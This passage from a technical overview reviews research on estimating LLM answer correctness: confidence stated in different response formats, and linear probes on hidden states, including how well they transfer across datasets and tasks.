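They also found that stated confidence depends heavily on the response format the prompt specifies. Scores barely correlated across three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal grades, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

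On factual questions in the same study, the probe's best layer predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94, but a simple baseline classifier whose only input was which words the question contained reached 0.67 to 0.89. Much of what a probe learns may therefore be which kinds of question are hard, and that knowledge is of little use when the questions change.

### Whether probes carry over to new tasks

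Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven datasets, including two with yes/no answers and two with multiple-choice answers. Linear probes on hidden states were hard to beat on the dataset they were trained on, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Probes performed clearly worse on other datasets, especially when the type of task also changed. Probes on compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, lost less performance than probes on raw hidden states.

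Other results also suggest that transfer is unreliable, though it doesn't always fail. *DECK* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 for probes trained and tested on TriviaQA. On a different set of questions, the probes failed at two of the four layers tested and were only slightly better than guessing at the other two. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that transfer can depend on direction. A probe trained on a fixed-label task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reached 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on the fixed-label task. These probes predicted the outcome of the model's own check of its answer rather than whether the answer was right.

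However, a drop on new data isn't always caused by the probe. Althoubi trained probes on mathematics problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. The change in their AUROC ranged from −0.21 to +0.15, with a fall for six of eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. The AUROC of agreement, which requires no training, fell for seven of the eight. Some of the drop must therefore come from the new questions being harder to score, for instance because they allow lucky guesses. A learned combination of six signals, including the probe and agreement, did no better on the new benchmarks than agreement alone.

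In a labelling task, a probe can also learn to detect which label the model chose instead of whether that label is right. This can be enough to score well if, for example, the shop's model is usually right when it answers "complaint" and often wrong when it answers "praise". *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) counters this by balancing the training data over four classes, so that the model's answer doesn't help predict whether it is right. These probes beat ordinary right-or-wrong probes in five of six tests on new data, although the ordinary ones were as good or better on familiar data for two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the balancing may not explain all of the improvement. All three models had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

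Some errors may be undetectable by any probe of this kind. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and that the hidden states for one class of false answers largely overlap with those for true ones. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, likewise found no universal signal of truthfulness, since their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. A shop that wants a probe should therefore label a few hundred of its own messages.

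A probe may not need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues passed text written by one model through a second, open model and applied a probe to the second model's hidden states. Their results suggest that the two models don't have to share an architecture. Such a probe would work as a wrapper around any language model, but it would require running a second one.
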